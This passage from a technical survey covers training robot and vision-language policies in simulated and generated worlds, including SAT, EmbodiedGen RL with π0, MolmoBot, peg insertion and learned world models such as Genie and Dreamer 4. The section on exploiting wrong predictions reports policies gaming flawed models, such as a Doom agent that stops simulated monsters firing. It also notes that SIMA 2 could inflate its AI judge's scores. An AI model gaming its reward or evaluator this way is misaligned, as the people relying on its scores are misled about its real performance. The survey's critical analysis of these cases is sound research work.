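Simulated houses can also provide training data for vision-language models that never move through them. These models often misjudge where things are in a picture, and one common explanation is that internet captions rarely give positions or distances. A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so a program can write spatial questions and compute the answers without human help.

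*SAT* (Ray, Duan and colleagues, 2024) produced 175,000 questions this way from 22,000 ProcTHOR scenes. Suppose a sofa is 3 metres ahead of the camera and 2 metres to its right, so it is about 3.6 metres away. The program turns the camera 90 degrees left, moves it forward 1 metre and measures the distance again, which is now about 4.2 metres. It then fills in a template question about whether turning left and moving forward would take the viewer closer to the sofa or further from it, and records "further" as the answer. The model is given only the first image, so it has to work out the effect of the movement.

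Brown, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *SIMS-V*, extended the method to video. A simulated camera tours a generated home, stopping to turn a full circle in the middle of each room, and the questions cover distances, directions and the order in which objects appeared. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowBench*, ask what would change if an object moved, such as whether a chair would still be visible. Their simulated training set has 420,000 questions from about 10,000 ProcTHOR houses. *Exemplar2VQA* (2026) has AI agents write the question-generating code, guided by examples.

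All three question sets improved models' answers about real images or video.

| Training questions | Model | Real test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Where objects are in still images (CV-Bench) | 51.7% | 75.6% |
| Ray and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 150 questions about movement and viewpoint | 41.6% | 54.9% |
| Brown and colleagues | LLaVA-Video-7B | Videos of real interiors (VSI-Bench) | 36.0% | 44.4% |
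| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Robot tabletop scenes after an imagined move | 42.7% | 59.6% |

Exact labels seem to make training more effective. Ray and colleagues also trained LLaVA on 225,000 questions about real photographs, with answers that a program inferred from estimated depth and labelled boxes around objects. That model scored 54.5% on CV-Bench. A model trained on 127,000 questions about simulated stationary scenes scored 66.4%, even though the test images were real.

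The improvements were uneven, however. LLaVA scored 54.9% on the questions about movement, which is hardly better than guessing, since each offered two choices. It scored 87.7% on similar questions about simulated images. Training also did little to improve answers about relationships absent from the simulated scenes, such as one person looking away from another.

In Brown and colleagues' tests, accuracy rose by 26 points for the order in which objects appeared and by 20 for distances, but fell by 6 for object sizes and by 3 for counting. Route planning, the skill closest to navigation, rose by less than 2 points and fell slightly on a version of the test designed to prevent guessing from statistical patterns. The training set contained no route-planning questions, so any gain had to come from the other skills. Training on three types of question (distance, direction and order of appearance)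 gave better overall results than training on a mix that copied the whole test.

After training on FlowBench, Qwen3-VL-8B also got worse at counting and at judging whether one object would hide another. The trained model scored 76.3% on FlowBench's simulated test, compared with 60.2% for GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models. On the real images, the trained model scored 59.6%, people scored 77.2%, and Astra scored 89.9%. Some of what the small model learned must therefore be specific to the simulator. This kind of training looks most useful for models small enough to run on a robot, since the largest models already answer such questions well.

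### Answering questions and finding the way

Navigation requires more than correctly describing a scene, such as saying that the sofa is to the left of the lamp. An agent must also choose which facts matter for its goal and act on them dozens of times in a row, with earlier mistakes affecting later steps. Ray and colleagues briefly tested the link between spatial question answering and navigation by showing models single frames from a navigation task and asking whether to go left, right or forward, without having an agent carry out the moves. The model trained on questions about movement chose correctly 51% of the time, compared with 40% for one trained only on stationary scenes.

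*Beyond Spatial Benchmarks* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that other teams had specialised for spatial questions by using each to steer an agent through HM3D buildings in the Habitat simulator. Each navigated worse than the general model it came from. With one navigation system, the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B found 40.3% of the objects, while the specialised versions found between 13.7% and 37.5%. A specialised version of the newer Qwen3-VL-8B found 46.7%, compared with 50.1% for the original.

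The five models did not include those trained on SAT, SIMS-V or FlowBench, so the result is a reason for caution about such data but does not test it directly. It also does not show why the specialised models did worse. Heavy training on short answers may have made them worse at following a navigation system's instructions, even if their spatial reasoning had improved.

Huang and colleagues then looked for spatial training that does help. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on different descriptions of the same scenes, without telling it which way to go. Training on general descriptions of object locations barely changed its success rate, from 59.2% to 59.5%. Descriptions that related the layout to the current goal, such as which direction was likely to lead to the sofa, raised it to 62.1%. This small gain held across three training runs, and training on scenes from another source produced a similar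 one.

Combining these goal-related descriptions with examples of good decisions worked better still. In a separate comparison, success was 59.6% with the decisions alone, 61.1% with the descriptions alone, and 65.5% with both. The gain appeared only when the model learned them as separate tasks. When it had to write out the description before choosing each move, success fell to 59.4%, perhaps because errors in the description carried over into the choice. The final system, which added further training stages, reached 77.4% when it chose its moves directly. Reasoning in words first lowered this to 69.4% and made each decision take about six times as long.

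## Grasping and placing objects after training in generated scenes

Training a robot to pick up an object requires a more accurate simulation than training it to find one. A gripper that closes a centimetre too far to one side may miss, and the object's mass and friction matter as soon as the fingers touch it. On a real robot, Ehsani and colleagues' policy found objects almost as often as in simulation but was only about half as good at picking them up. The most direct evidence that generated scenes can help teach this skill comes from an experiment at Horizon Robotics, the company behind much of EmbodiedGen V2.

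### Reinforcement learning in 100 generated scenes

When developers train large robot models further on real hardware, they can rarely set up more than a few scenes, so the extra training tends to turn a broadly capable model into one that works only in those scenes. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) moved this training into simulation and used EmbodiedGen to make the scenes.

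Their policy was π0, a VLA with about 3 billion parameters. It had already learned by imitation from BridgeV2, a collection of real robot demonstrations. More than 70% of these show a robot picking something up and putting it somewhere else. The policy receives an image from one camera, a written instruction and the gripper's position, and outputs four gripper movements at a time.

Each of the 100 scenes had its own background, objects and instruction. In one, the robot had to put a carrot on a plate while ignoring a knife and a bowl. Of the 100 scenes, 85 needed no manual repair. Generating the full set took about 78 hours on one graphics card, a small part of the total computation, since training took five days on eight larger cards, or 960 card-hours.

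The reward was 1 for success and 0 for anything else, where success meant:

contact(A, B) ∧ ¬contact(A, table) ∧ ¬contact(A, robot)

A is the object to move, B is the place to put it, ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The carrot must touch the plate without touching the table or the gripper. This rule covered all 100 scenes because the tasks were similar.

This reward gives no partial credit, so a policy that never succeeds by accident would learn nothing from it. π0 succeeded in 9.7% of its attempts before the extra training, which was often enough for it to learn. The real demonstrations were therefore essential to the method.

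Choi and colleagues also had to adapt PPO, because π0 doesn't supply the action probabilities that PPO compares. π0 uses flow matching, which refines random numbers into an action over ten steps. The team added a small amount of learned noise to each step, making it a random draw with a known probability. They could then multiply the steps' probabilities together to compute the ratio PPO uses.

These ratios could become extreme, so the team raised them to the power of 0.2. A ratio of 2 then becomes about 1.15, which is within PPO's usual limit of 1.2. Without this change, most updates hit the limit and training soon collapsed. Training also tended to collapse when the team updated only the part of the model that produces actions and froze the part that interprets images and language.

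The ten refinement steps were unnecessary. Policies that used one, two and four steps succeeded in 79.8%, 77.2% and 77.3% of simulated attempts, respectively, though each result comes from a single training run. Using one step instead of ten cut the time to compute each set of movements from 0.172 to 0.073 seconds.

### How the number of scenes affected success

To measure how much scene variety helps, Choi and colleagues drew three random sets of 50 scenes from the 100. For each set, they trained separate policies on 1, 3, 10, 25 and 50 scenes, then tested them on the other 50 scenes. Every policy had the same computing budget. The table gives averages over the three sets.

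| Scenes used in training | Success in those scenes | Success in unseen scenes | Gain in unseen scenes per added scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% | (starting point) |
| 3 | 88.7% | 61.3% | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 87.0% | 72.4% | 1.6 points |
| 25 | 84.3% | 77.6% | 0.35 points |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% | 0.01 points |

Training on 50 scenes instead of one raised the success rate by 24.7 percentage points, with almost all of the gain coming from the first 25. A policy trained on all 100 scenes did no better. It succeeded in 78.9% of attempts across the full set, while the policies trained on 50 succeeded in 79.2%, even though half of the 100 scenes were new to them.

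Part of this levelling off may come from the fixed amount of training, because a policy trained on 50 scenes spends only a fiftieth of its practice in each. Choi and colleagues suspect that more computing power would make larger sets of scenes more useful. But the policies trained on 50 scenes already did only 2.6 points worse in unseen scenes than in familiar ones. More variety can do little to narrow a gap that small, so further progress would have to come from doing better in both.

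The original π0 succeeded in 9.6% of attempts in the unseen scenes. Reinforcement learning in a single generated scene raised that by about 44 percentage points, and adding 49 more scenes raised it by about another 25. Most of the improvement came from practising by trial and error, and a smaller but substantial part came from the variety of scenes.

Choi and colleagues also trained one policy in three hand-made tabletop scenes from SimplerEnv, an existing simulated benchmark. It mastered those scenes but succeeded in only 36.5% of attempts in unseen generated scenes, compared with 61.3% for policies trained in three generated scenes. This comparison favours training in generated scenes, because the same software made the generated training scenes and the test scenes. The team also built two fairer sets of test scenes by hand, filling one with Google's scans of real products and the other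 with objects from a different generator, Hunyuan3D.

| Test scenes | Trained in 3 hand-made scenes | Trained in 1 generated scene | Trained in 3 generated scenes | Trained in many generated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen EmbodiedGen scenes | 36.5% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 77.9% (50 scenes) |
| Google's scanned objects | 35.2% | 42.3% | 48.8% | 62.7% (25 scenes) |
| Hunyuan3D objects | 38.4% | 42.7% | 50.0% | 63.3% (50 scenes) |

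Policies trained in three generated scenes outscored those trained in three hand-made scenes by 25 points on EmbodiedGen's test set, but by only 12 to 14 points on the two outside sets. About half of the 25-point lead therefore came from the resemblance between training and test scenes. The remaining lead is considerable, although three different hand-made scenes might have done better. Unfamiliar objects also limited the policies trained in many scenes, which scored about 15 points lower on the outside sets than on EmbodiedGen's.

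### The trained policy on a real arm

Choi and colleagues then used a real WidowX arm with a webcam to compare the original π0 policy with a version trained in all 100 generated scenes. They set up 12 tabletop scenes and ran each policy 10 times in each, for 120 attempts per policy.

| | Original π0 | After training in generated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted the correct object | 45.0% | 88.3% |
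| Completed the task | 21.7% | 75.0% |
| Failed by missing, dropping or misplacing an object | 66.7% | 18.3% |
| Failed by misunderstanding the task | 18.3% | 6.7% |

Some failed attempts appear in both of the last two rows. The average time for a successful attempt also fell slightly, from 11.5 seconds to 10.2.

The 75.0% is 90 successes in 120 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate from about 67% to 82%. The range for the original policy, which succeeded 26 times, is about 15% to 30%. Chance can't explain the improvement of 53 points, which has a margin of about 11 points either way. Attempts in the same scene resemble one another, which could make this margin too narrow, but treating the 12 scenes as the sample gives almost the same margin. The trained policy also did better in every scene, by at least 30 points.

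The policy was weakest with unfamiliar objects and awkward shapes. It put a screwdriver, which had not appeared in its simulated training, into a basket in 5 of 10 attempts, while the original policy never did. When stacking one teacup on another, it lifted the correct cup every time but completed the stack only half the time. In one attempt to put broccoli on a mug, the broccoli hit the rim and rolled out of the arm's reach. Choi and colleagues report that objects moving out of reach caused a significant share of failures.

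The simulation didn't need especially accurate physics for this. Picking up a small object and setting it down tolerates errors in mass and friction that would matter more for pushing or insertion. The team randomized the lighting and the positions of the objects, robot and camera, but doesn't list mass or friction among the randomized properties. It found that it could largely skip system identification as long as the real and simulated arms both reached the commanded positions. The team also shrank any simulated object too large for the gripper, which opens to at most 74 millimetres, so the objects' sizes weren't always realistic.

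Choi and colleagues measured the 24.7-point benefit of variety only in simulation. On the real arm, they ran just the original policy and the one trained in 100 scenes. They showed that reinforcement learning in generated scenes improves real performance, but did not test whether 100 scenes work better in reality than one, or than three hand-made ones.

The real-robot improvement that *EmbodiedGen V2* cites comes from this experiment, so it isn't a second confirmation. The experiment also covers only one robot, one base model and one kind of task. Choi and colleagues chose pick-and-place mainly because EmbodiedGen could not yet reliably generate the objects needed for other tasks, such as ones with moving parts.

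### Policies that use no real robot data

Because π0 began with real demonstrations, its success doesn't show whether a robot can learn to handle objects from simulation alone. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, tests this with a policy called MolmoBot. The policy starts from a vision-language model trained on images, video and text, and all its robot training data is simulated.

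The rooms were procedurally generated, which makes them closer to ProcTHOR's houses than to scenes from a neural 3D generator. A scripted planner with full knowledge of each scene produced the demonstrations by choosing a grasp, checking that the arm could reach it and carrying out the task. If the planner dropped the object, it tried again, and training gave these retries three times the usual weight so that the policy would learn to recover from mistakes. The dataset has 1.7 million demonstrations in about 94,000 environments, or 5,704 hours of robot time. At cloud prices of $2 to $5 per hour of data, it would cost about $11,000 to $29,000 to produce.

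The Ai2 team tested MolmoBot on a real Franka arm in four rooms at two institutions. The team also retrained the π0 design on simulated data to separate the effect of the data from that of the model.

| Policy | Robot data used in training | Success in 120 real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | Simulated only | 79.2% |
| π0.5, the successor to π0 | More than 10,000 hours of real data | 39.2% |
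| π0 design, retrained by Ai2 | Simulated only | 46.7% |
| π0 | More than 10,000 hours of real data | 9.2% |

The two π0 rows are the fairer comparison because those policies share a design. Both comparisons, however, depend on where the cameras were. MolmoBot was trained with cameras in random positions, while the other policies were trained mostly on views from over the robot's shoulder. In the one room with that over-the-shoulder view, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 30 attempts and MolmoBot in 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A version of MolmoBot that used only the current images succeeded in 26. Much of the advantage of the simulated data may therefore come from its varied camera positions, which are easy to produce in a simulator.

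Tasks with moving parts went less well. A version of MolmoBot that specialised in doors, running on a wheeled two-armed robot called the RB-Y1, opened 77.7% of them in simulation. On three real doors, it grasped the handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two, though hardware faults disrupted five of the nine. In simulation, a policy trained on several tasks opened cabinets, drawers and appliances in only 25.2% of attempts.

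*MolmoB0T* also appears to contradict Choi and colleagues about the value of more scenes. The Ai2 team trained object-picking policies on a fixed total of 50,000 demonstrations and found that spreading these over more environments made little difference. Adding more kinds of object improved success in simulation but not on the real robot. Success did rise as the team increased the number of demonstrations in the same 5,000 environments from 10,000 to 50,000.

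The two results are consistent if more variety stops helping after a small number of scenes. Choi and colleagues saw almost no gain beyond 25 scenes, and the Ai2 team says it would need to test smaller numbers of environments to settle the question. Each of the Ai2 environments also contains several rooms, which adds variety. Objects may matter too, because each new scene in Choi and colleagues' experiment added about five new objects along with a new background, and the experiment can't show which of the two helped. A robot arm working at a table may also need less variety in its surroundings than a robot searching a house. For house search, Ehsani and colleagues found that training on 10,000 layouts worked much better than training on 100.

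Humanoid robots have also learned to pick things up by training on generated data. *GRAIL* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that creates the demonstrations with a video generator. The system places a 3D object and a human figure with the robot's proportions in a simulated scene, renders one image and uses the generator to extend it into a video of the person handling the object. Other programs then recover the motion in 3D, which is easier than with an ordinary video because the object's shape, the camera's position and the true scale are already known. Reinforcement learning in simulation adapts the motion to what the robot can physically do, and a final policy learns to act from the robot's head camera.

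On a real Unitree G1, the policy picked up five objects it had trained with in 42 of 50 attempts (84%) and five new ones in 40 of 50 (80%). With so few attempts, the true rates could plausibly range from about 71% to 92% for the trained objects and 67% to 89% for the new ones. Success ranged from 10 out of 10 for a spray can to 5 out of 10 for a lint roller. A separate policy climbed stairs with 90% success. Xie and colleagues trained these policies only on generated data, but the policies control the robot through SONIC, the NVIDIA tracker that learned from recorded human movement, so the robot's balance and coordination still came partly from real people.

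*FetchMan* (2026) identifies a weakness of scripted demonstrations in another humanoid system trained entirely in simulation. A script divides a task into phases, such as walking, reaching and grasping, and may switch between them at a moment that nothing in the camera images reveals, so a policy that copies the script can't determine when to switch. *FetchMan* corrects this by adding reinforcement learning that starts a group of attempts from the same simulated state and compares their results. This is one of the clearer cases where simulation provides a better way to learn as well as cheaper data.

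### Precise assembly

Putting a peg in a tight hole depends much more on contact than putting a carrot on a plate does. Three teams reported in 2026 that policies trained only in simulation could insert pegs on real robots.

Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *InsertAnything*, worked with gaps as small as 0.02 millimetres, about a fifth of the thickness of a sheet of paper. An ordinary reward for getting closer to the goal can teach a robot to push down before the peg is lined up, which jams it. Ma and colleagues therefore multiplied the reward for moving down by two other terms:

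exp(−κd) · m · r

Here r is the reward for downward progress, d is the sideways distance from the hole, κ sets how sharply that distance reduces the reward, and m is 1 when the peg is turned to nearly the right angle and 0 otherwise. A badly aligned peg therefore gets almost no reward for moving down. The policy also receives the force on the robot's fingertips, so it can use touch to find the hole when the hole's recorded position is slightly wrong.

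A policy trained only on simulated hexagonal pegs succeeded in 95.0% of attempts across eight real insertion tasks it had never practised. The system also scored 20 out of 20 on a standard peg-in-hole benchmark, with the robot performing the insertions by itself. It was the first to reach that score under the benchmark's human-in-the-loop rules.

*Blind Precise Assembly* (2026) gives the policy even less information. The policy receives only readings from the robot's joints and gripper, without a camera, a force sensor or the hole's location. It learned to press the peg against the surface and sweep it around until it drops into the hole.

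*Play2Perfect* (Lum, Kedia and colleagues, 2026) attempted the whole job with a five-fingered hand, which has to pick up the part and turn it before inserting it. The hand practised moving simulated blocks and cylinders into random positions before training on assembly. On a simplified task, this practice cut assembly training from more than 100 hours to 4. Policies that had practised with 1,000 shapes did better at assembly than those that had practised with 10 or 100, so variety helped here too, even though the shapes did not resemble the real parts.

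| System | Where each attempt starts | What the policy senses | Success on real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Blind Precise Assembly* | Peg in the gripper, touching the surface near the hole | Joint and gripper positions | 73% of 237 attempts; 66% with a gap of 0.5 mm on each side |
| Ma and colleagues | Part in the gripper, hole position measured beforehand | Hole position, gripper motion and fingertip force | 95.0% across eight unseen tasks |
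| Lum and colleagues | Part lying on the table | Positions of the part and fixture, tracked by camera | 60% with a 0.5 mm gap; over 50% for screwing and multi-part assembly |

Success was lowest when the robot had to do the most on its own. Lum and colleagues enlarged some parts to three times their original size to suit the robot's hand and the camera tracking, and they tested each real-world task only 10 or 20 times.

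These results suggest that simulated contact can be accurate enough to be useful, but they add little to the case for generated rooms. None of the three policies receives a camera image directly, so a realistic workshop around the peg would not have improved their training. Training them required accurate part shapes, which engineers already have in design files, and varied practice in making contact.

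### World Labs' hour-long runs

Choi and colleagues generate many imaginary scenes to train a general skill, while World Labs uses a system that came from SceniX to rebuild one real task as a simulation and then vary it thousands of times. In July 2026, World Labs reported that policies trained with its system worked on five types of robot with "zero real-world training data".

| Robot | Task | Reported result |
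|---|---|---|
| RB-Y1 | Routing a power cord around a refrigerator with two arms | One hour without intervention |
| YAM | Routing, plugging in and unplugging a cable | One hour without intervention |
| Flexiv | Moving test tubes between tight holders | One hour without intervention |
| xArm | Taking markers from a pile one at a time | One hour without intervention |
| xArm | Taking pencils from a pile one at a time | One hour without intervention |
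| ALOHA | Packing a box with two arms | Success on video, including under changed lighting |

The tasks are impressive, especially those with cables, which bend in ways that are difficult to simulate. *MolmoB0T* excludes soft objects for this reason. An hour-long run is also a harder test than the short run in a video clip, because the policy has to start each attempt from whatever state the last one left.

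But World Labs did not publish success rates for these policies, or how many attempts each hour contained. The company says the robots ran "without failure or human intervention", but how strong that evidence is depends on the number of attempts. If a robot took 30 seconds to move each marker, it made 120 attempts in the hour, and a perfect record would suggest a true failure rate below about 2.5%. If routing a cord took five minutes, the hour contained only 12 attempts, and the true failure rate could be as high as 22%. World Labs also doesn't define failure, so it is unclear whether dropping a marker and picking it up again would count. Nor does it say how many runs it made before choosing these five. It counted real trials only when checking whether simulation ranks policies correctly on a cube-handover task.

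"Zero real-world training data" also needs some interpretation. The policy may never train on the recordings of the real task, which include demonstrations, but those recordings shape the world it trains in. In its conclusion, the company describes the real-world training data as "minimal" rather than zero.

World Labs says its results show "for the first time" that policies trained entirely in simulation transfer directly across diverse robots and tasks, while simulated tests predict how policies will perform on hardware. Earlier work contradicts the first half of this claim. MolmoBot ran on two kinds of robot four months earlier, with published success rates, although its results on the second were poor. In assembly, Ma and colleagues list several older systems that transferred from simulation to real robots, including IndustReal, which handled multiple tasks, and FORGE, which inserted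 pegs, meshed gears and threaded nuts.

Rebuilding a real task in simulation wasn't new either. *LEGS* (2026), a paper on training humanoids in Gaussian splat scenes, cites an earlier method that did this, *Reconciling Reality through Simulation*, as well as PolaRiS, which rebuilds real scenes to evaluate general-purpose robot policies. More narrowly, World Labs may be the first to combine training and evaluation across so many robots and include soft objects such as cables. Without published success rates, nobody outside the company can tell how well the combination works.

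## Worlds generated by learned models of video and motion

In the experiments described so far, programmers wrote the rules for how robots and objects moved. A physics engine can use those rules to calculate how a peg enters a hole, but only if it has an accurate shape for each part. The calculation is much harder for a towel or a cable. A learned simulator is a neural network trained on recordings of people, game characters or robots acting, and it predicts what will happen next without written rules of motion. One example is Google DeepMind's Genie. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a Genie researcher explains that the model predicts how water spills or a ball rolls "with no game engine running in the background".

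### Predicting the next frame

Each training example contains several recorded frames, the action that followed them and the frame that came next. The network predicts that next frame, and training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the difference between the predicted and recorded frames. To use the network as a simulator, a developer gives it some starting frames and lets an agent choose an action. The network predicts the next frame and adds it to the history, and the agent then chooses another action.

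Predicting every pixel directly is expensive, so many models first compress each frame into a smaller set of numbers, the latent state. The network then predicts the next latent state:

ẑ_{t+1} = F(z_{t−H}, …, z_t, a_t)

Here z_t is the latent state at step t, a_t is the action, H is the number of earlier states the network receives, and the hat marks a prediction. The earlier states show how things are moving. A second network, the decoder, turns the predicted state back into an image.

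F serves the same purpose as the rule p(s′, r | s, a) in an ordinary training environment, but it works from a compressed record of what the cameras saw, which may leave out part of the true state, and it doesn't supply a reward.

### How small errors grow

Each prediction becomes part of the input for the next one, so errors carry forward. Suppose every step adds an error of at most ε, and any existing error grows by a factor of L. After T steps, the error is at most:

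e_T ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1))

If a model misplaces a mug by 0.1 millimetres at each step and the errors add up (L = 1), the mug could be 2 centimetres out of place after 200 steps. If existing errors also grow by 2% per step, the maximum error rises to about 26 centimetres. But if they shrink by 5% per step, as they might when the mug is sliding to the bottom of a bowl, the maximum is only 2 millimetres. How long a learned simulator remains useful therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

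The problem gets worse in use because the history, which contains only real frames in ordinary training, fills up with the network's own predictions, whose flaws the network has never learned to handle. Genie 3 produces 1,440 frames a minute, each dependent on earlier ones. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say this makes generating an interactive world harder than generating a whole video at once.

### How policies exploit a wrong prediction

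Reinforcement learning can turn a model's errors into a bigger problem, because it actively searches for whatever scores well. A policy's return in the model can be written as:

Ĵ(π) = J(π) + b(π)

J(π) is the return the policy would earn in the real environment, and b(π) is the model's error in predicting it. Training maximizes the predicted return Ĵ, so it may produce a poor policy with a large b. If a model wrongly shows a drawer springing open whenever the gripper taps the cabinet, a policy trained in it will learn to tap cabinets.

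In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), which Google credits with popularising the term "world model", David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a policy inside a learned model of a level from the game Doom. Monsters throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives. In one version, the policy survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the game, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random. The policy had exploited a flaw in the model by moving in ways that stopped its monsters from firing.

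Ha and Schmidhuber then made the model's predictions more random, so that such tricks no longer worked reliably. The new policy averaged 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the game. As with domain randomization, a less predictable simulator produced a policy that transferred better.

Conventional simulators also have faults that a policy can exploit, such as drawers in ManiSkill that open by themselves. But a programmer can often trace such a fault to a particular mesh or line of code and fix it. An error in a learned model cannot be traced to one place, and the usual remedy is more data or more training.

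### Genie 3 and its successor

Google DeepMind introduced Genie 3 in August 2025. It generates 720p images at 24 frames per second, and its worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes. Its visual memory reaches back about one minute, so a building can look the same when it comes back into view. If a robot returned to a kitchen after a longer absence, the kitchen might have changed.

Besides the narrow range of actions, Parker-Holder and Fruchter list other limits that matter for training. Genie 3 can't accurately model several independent agents interacting, so it is poorly suited to practising work around people. It also can't reproduce real locations exactly, and text in its worlds is often legible only if the user included it in the description.

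In January 2026, Google opened Genie 3 to some paying subscribers in the United States (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). The driverless-car company Waymo built a driving simulator on it (Waymo, 2026). The heise online article *Like 2021 with LLMs* reported that by May Google had also announced worlds based on real places from Street View, and that the Genie team was thinking mainly of uses in robotics and disaster simulation.

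*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced the successor on 27 October, and *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its release to subscribers on 18 November. The new model generates sound as well as images, and uses Google's Gemini models to plan events and help keep the world coherent.

Genie 4 supports shorter continuous interaction than Genie 3, around a minute compared with a few minutes, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page. The page also warns that objects and visual details can drift, especially in longer sessions, after several complex edits or as the user moves around. A robot could practise opening a drawer in a minute, but searching a whole house could easily take longer.

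The same page shows an early robotics experiment in which Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, plans a task and sends each step to Genie 4 as a text caption while the world is running. Google DeepMind says this opens up "an infinite playground for robotics simulations", but gives no measured results. A caption can tell a simulated robot to pick up a pipette, but the experiment doesn't show whether Genie 4 responds correctly to the joint or gripper movements that a real robot's policy must output.

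### SIMA 2's practice in games and Genie worlds

When Genie 3 appeared, DeepMind had shown only that an existing agent could act in the model's worlds. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) then tested whether an agent could improve by practising in them.

SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini trained further on recordings of people playing video games, and then by reinforcement learning in those games. It takes the screen image as input and controls the keyboard and mouse, without access to the game's internal state. This makes it suitable for Genie, which has no internal record of object positions.

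Genie also supplies no tasks or rewards, so the team used two more Gemini models to provide them. One proposes a task that the agent can probably do in its current situation. The other scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as a success. The team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with people's preferences on a small set of recordings. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts and tries again.

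The team first tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had never played. On a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire, the agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for at least several hours.

Those scores came from the same judge that had guided the training, so the agent could have learned to get higher scores without playing much better. In a second, more independent test, a person instructed the agent to work through the game's sequence of tools and buildings. After practising tasks that Gemini proposed, the agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

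ASKA, however, is an ordinary game with a conventional engine. To test the agent in generated worlds, the team split a set of Genie 3 environments into urban ones for training and natural ones for testing. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop or a red mushroom in the countryside. Practice improved the agent's scores on nearly all the urban tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved scores on most of the natural tasks, although the agent had never practised in those environments.

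This is evidence that practice in one kind of generated world can help in another. The SIMA Team calls it a "first preliminary working example" of an agent learning inside a general world model. But Genie 3 generated both the training worlds and the test worlds, so the agent could have raised its scores in both by learning a habit that works only because of how Genie 3 predicts the next frame. A judge that watched only the video might also count the task as complete if a lollipop appeared from nowhere. The team did not run the improved agent on a robot, and it lists precise low-level control among SIMA 2's weaknesses.

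### Dreamer 4 and the Minecraft diamond

Dreamer 4 provides a cleaner test, because its developers trained it inside a learned model of Minecraft and then tested it in the game itself. Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap described it in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). Its task was to obtain a diamond, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. A player has to collect wood, make a series of better tools, mine stone and iron, and dig deep underground.

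Hafner and colleagues trained a world model on recordings of people playing a game, then trained a policy to copy the players. The policy then practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model, without playing the game itself. Two choices limited the problems described above. Practice runs began from moments in the recordings, so the model never had to predict an entire game, and a penalty discouraged the policy from straying too far from human play, because the model's predictions would be less reliable there.

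Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the real Minecraft game after learning only from recordings. Practice inside the model also made it better at the harder steps than imitation alone had. It found a diamond in fewer than 1% of its attempts, so the method can work but has not been shown to be reliable. Minecraft is also easier to predict than a kitchen in some ways, because its world consists of regular blocks that obey the same rules in every recording.

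### 1X's video model for humanoids

The robotics company 1X was an early developer of learned simulators for physical robots. According to The Decoder's *1X Technologies uses world models to optimize robot training*, 1X trained a video model on thousands of hours of its EVE humanoids working in homes and offices. In one demonstration, the company gave the model the same starting images of several boxes with three different sets of actions. In each generated video, the boxes the gripper grasped moved with it and the others stayed in place.

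1X said its model could predict what happens when a robot opens a door or drawer or folds a T-shirt. It acknowledged that objects sometimes changed colour or shape, and that the physics could be wrong. 1X's immediate aim was to use the model to test policies. One T-shirt-folding policy had performed worse over 50 days, and changing surroundings made such changes in performance hard to measure on real robots. Training robots in the model was a long-term aim, so this work isn't evidence that a policy can learn there.

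### 3D World Simulator

*Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, autumn 2026) reports training real robot policies on data from a learned simulator. The simulator, called 3D World Simulator, predicts how a scene changes in three dimensions rather than as a flat image. The team included SceniX co-founder Yunzhu Li.

The system starts with coloured 3D points from three fixed cameras and one on each of the robot's two wrists. It sorts the points into small cubes of space, called voxels, and compresses these into a latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from recent ones and the robot's action. The decoder turns the predicted state into Gaussian splats, which a program can render from any angle, and into points that carry readings from touch sensors on the robot's fingertips.

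Many earlier 3D models had to track each point over time, which is difficult when, for example, a towel folds over and hides half of its surface. Voxels stay in the same place, so Wang and colleagues can train the network to predict what each voxel will contain without tracking points.

To limit the build-up of errors, the team made the network practise on its own predictions. During training, it runs for K steps without correction and minimises this error:

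(1/K) Σ γ^(k−1) ‖ẑ_{t+k} − z_{t+k}‖², summed from k = 1 to K

As in the return, γ gives later steps less weight. The team starts with a small K and gradually increases it. They also add random noise to the history so that the network learns to cope with imperfect inputs.

Wang and colleagues compared the system with six others on tasks such as folding cloth, packing a box and threading a rope. Each model ran for 200 steps without receiving any new real frames. The table gives the average distance between predicted and real points, where lower is better.

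| Model | What it predicts | Error over the whole scene | Error on objects only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot4DGen | Video | 10.43 | 15.97 |
| Interactive World Simulator | Video | 10.81 | 17.69 |
| Cosmos | Video | 12.43 | 16.64 |
| ParticleFormer | 3D points | 13.78 | 20.23 |
| PointWorld | 3D points | 15.32 | 21.74 |
| Particle-Grid Neural Dynamics | 3D points | 17.11 | 25.48 |
| 3D World Simulator | 3D voxels and points | 7.72 | 11.52 |

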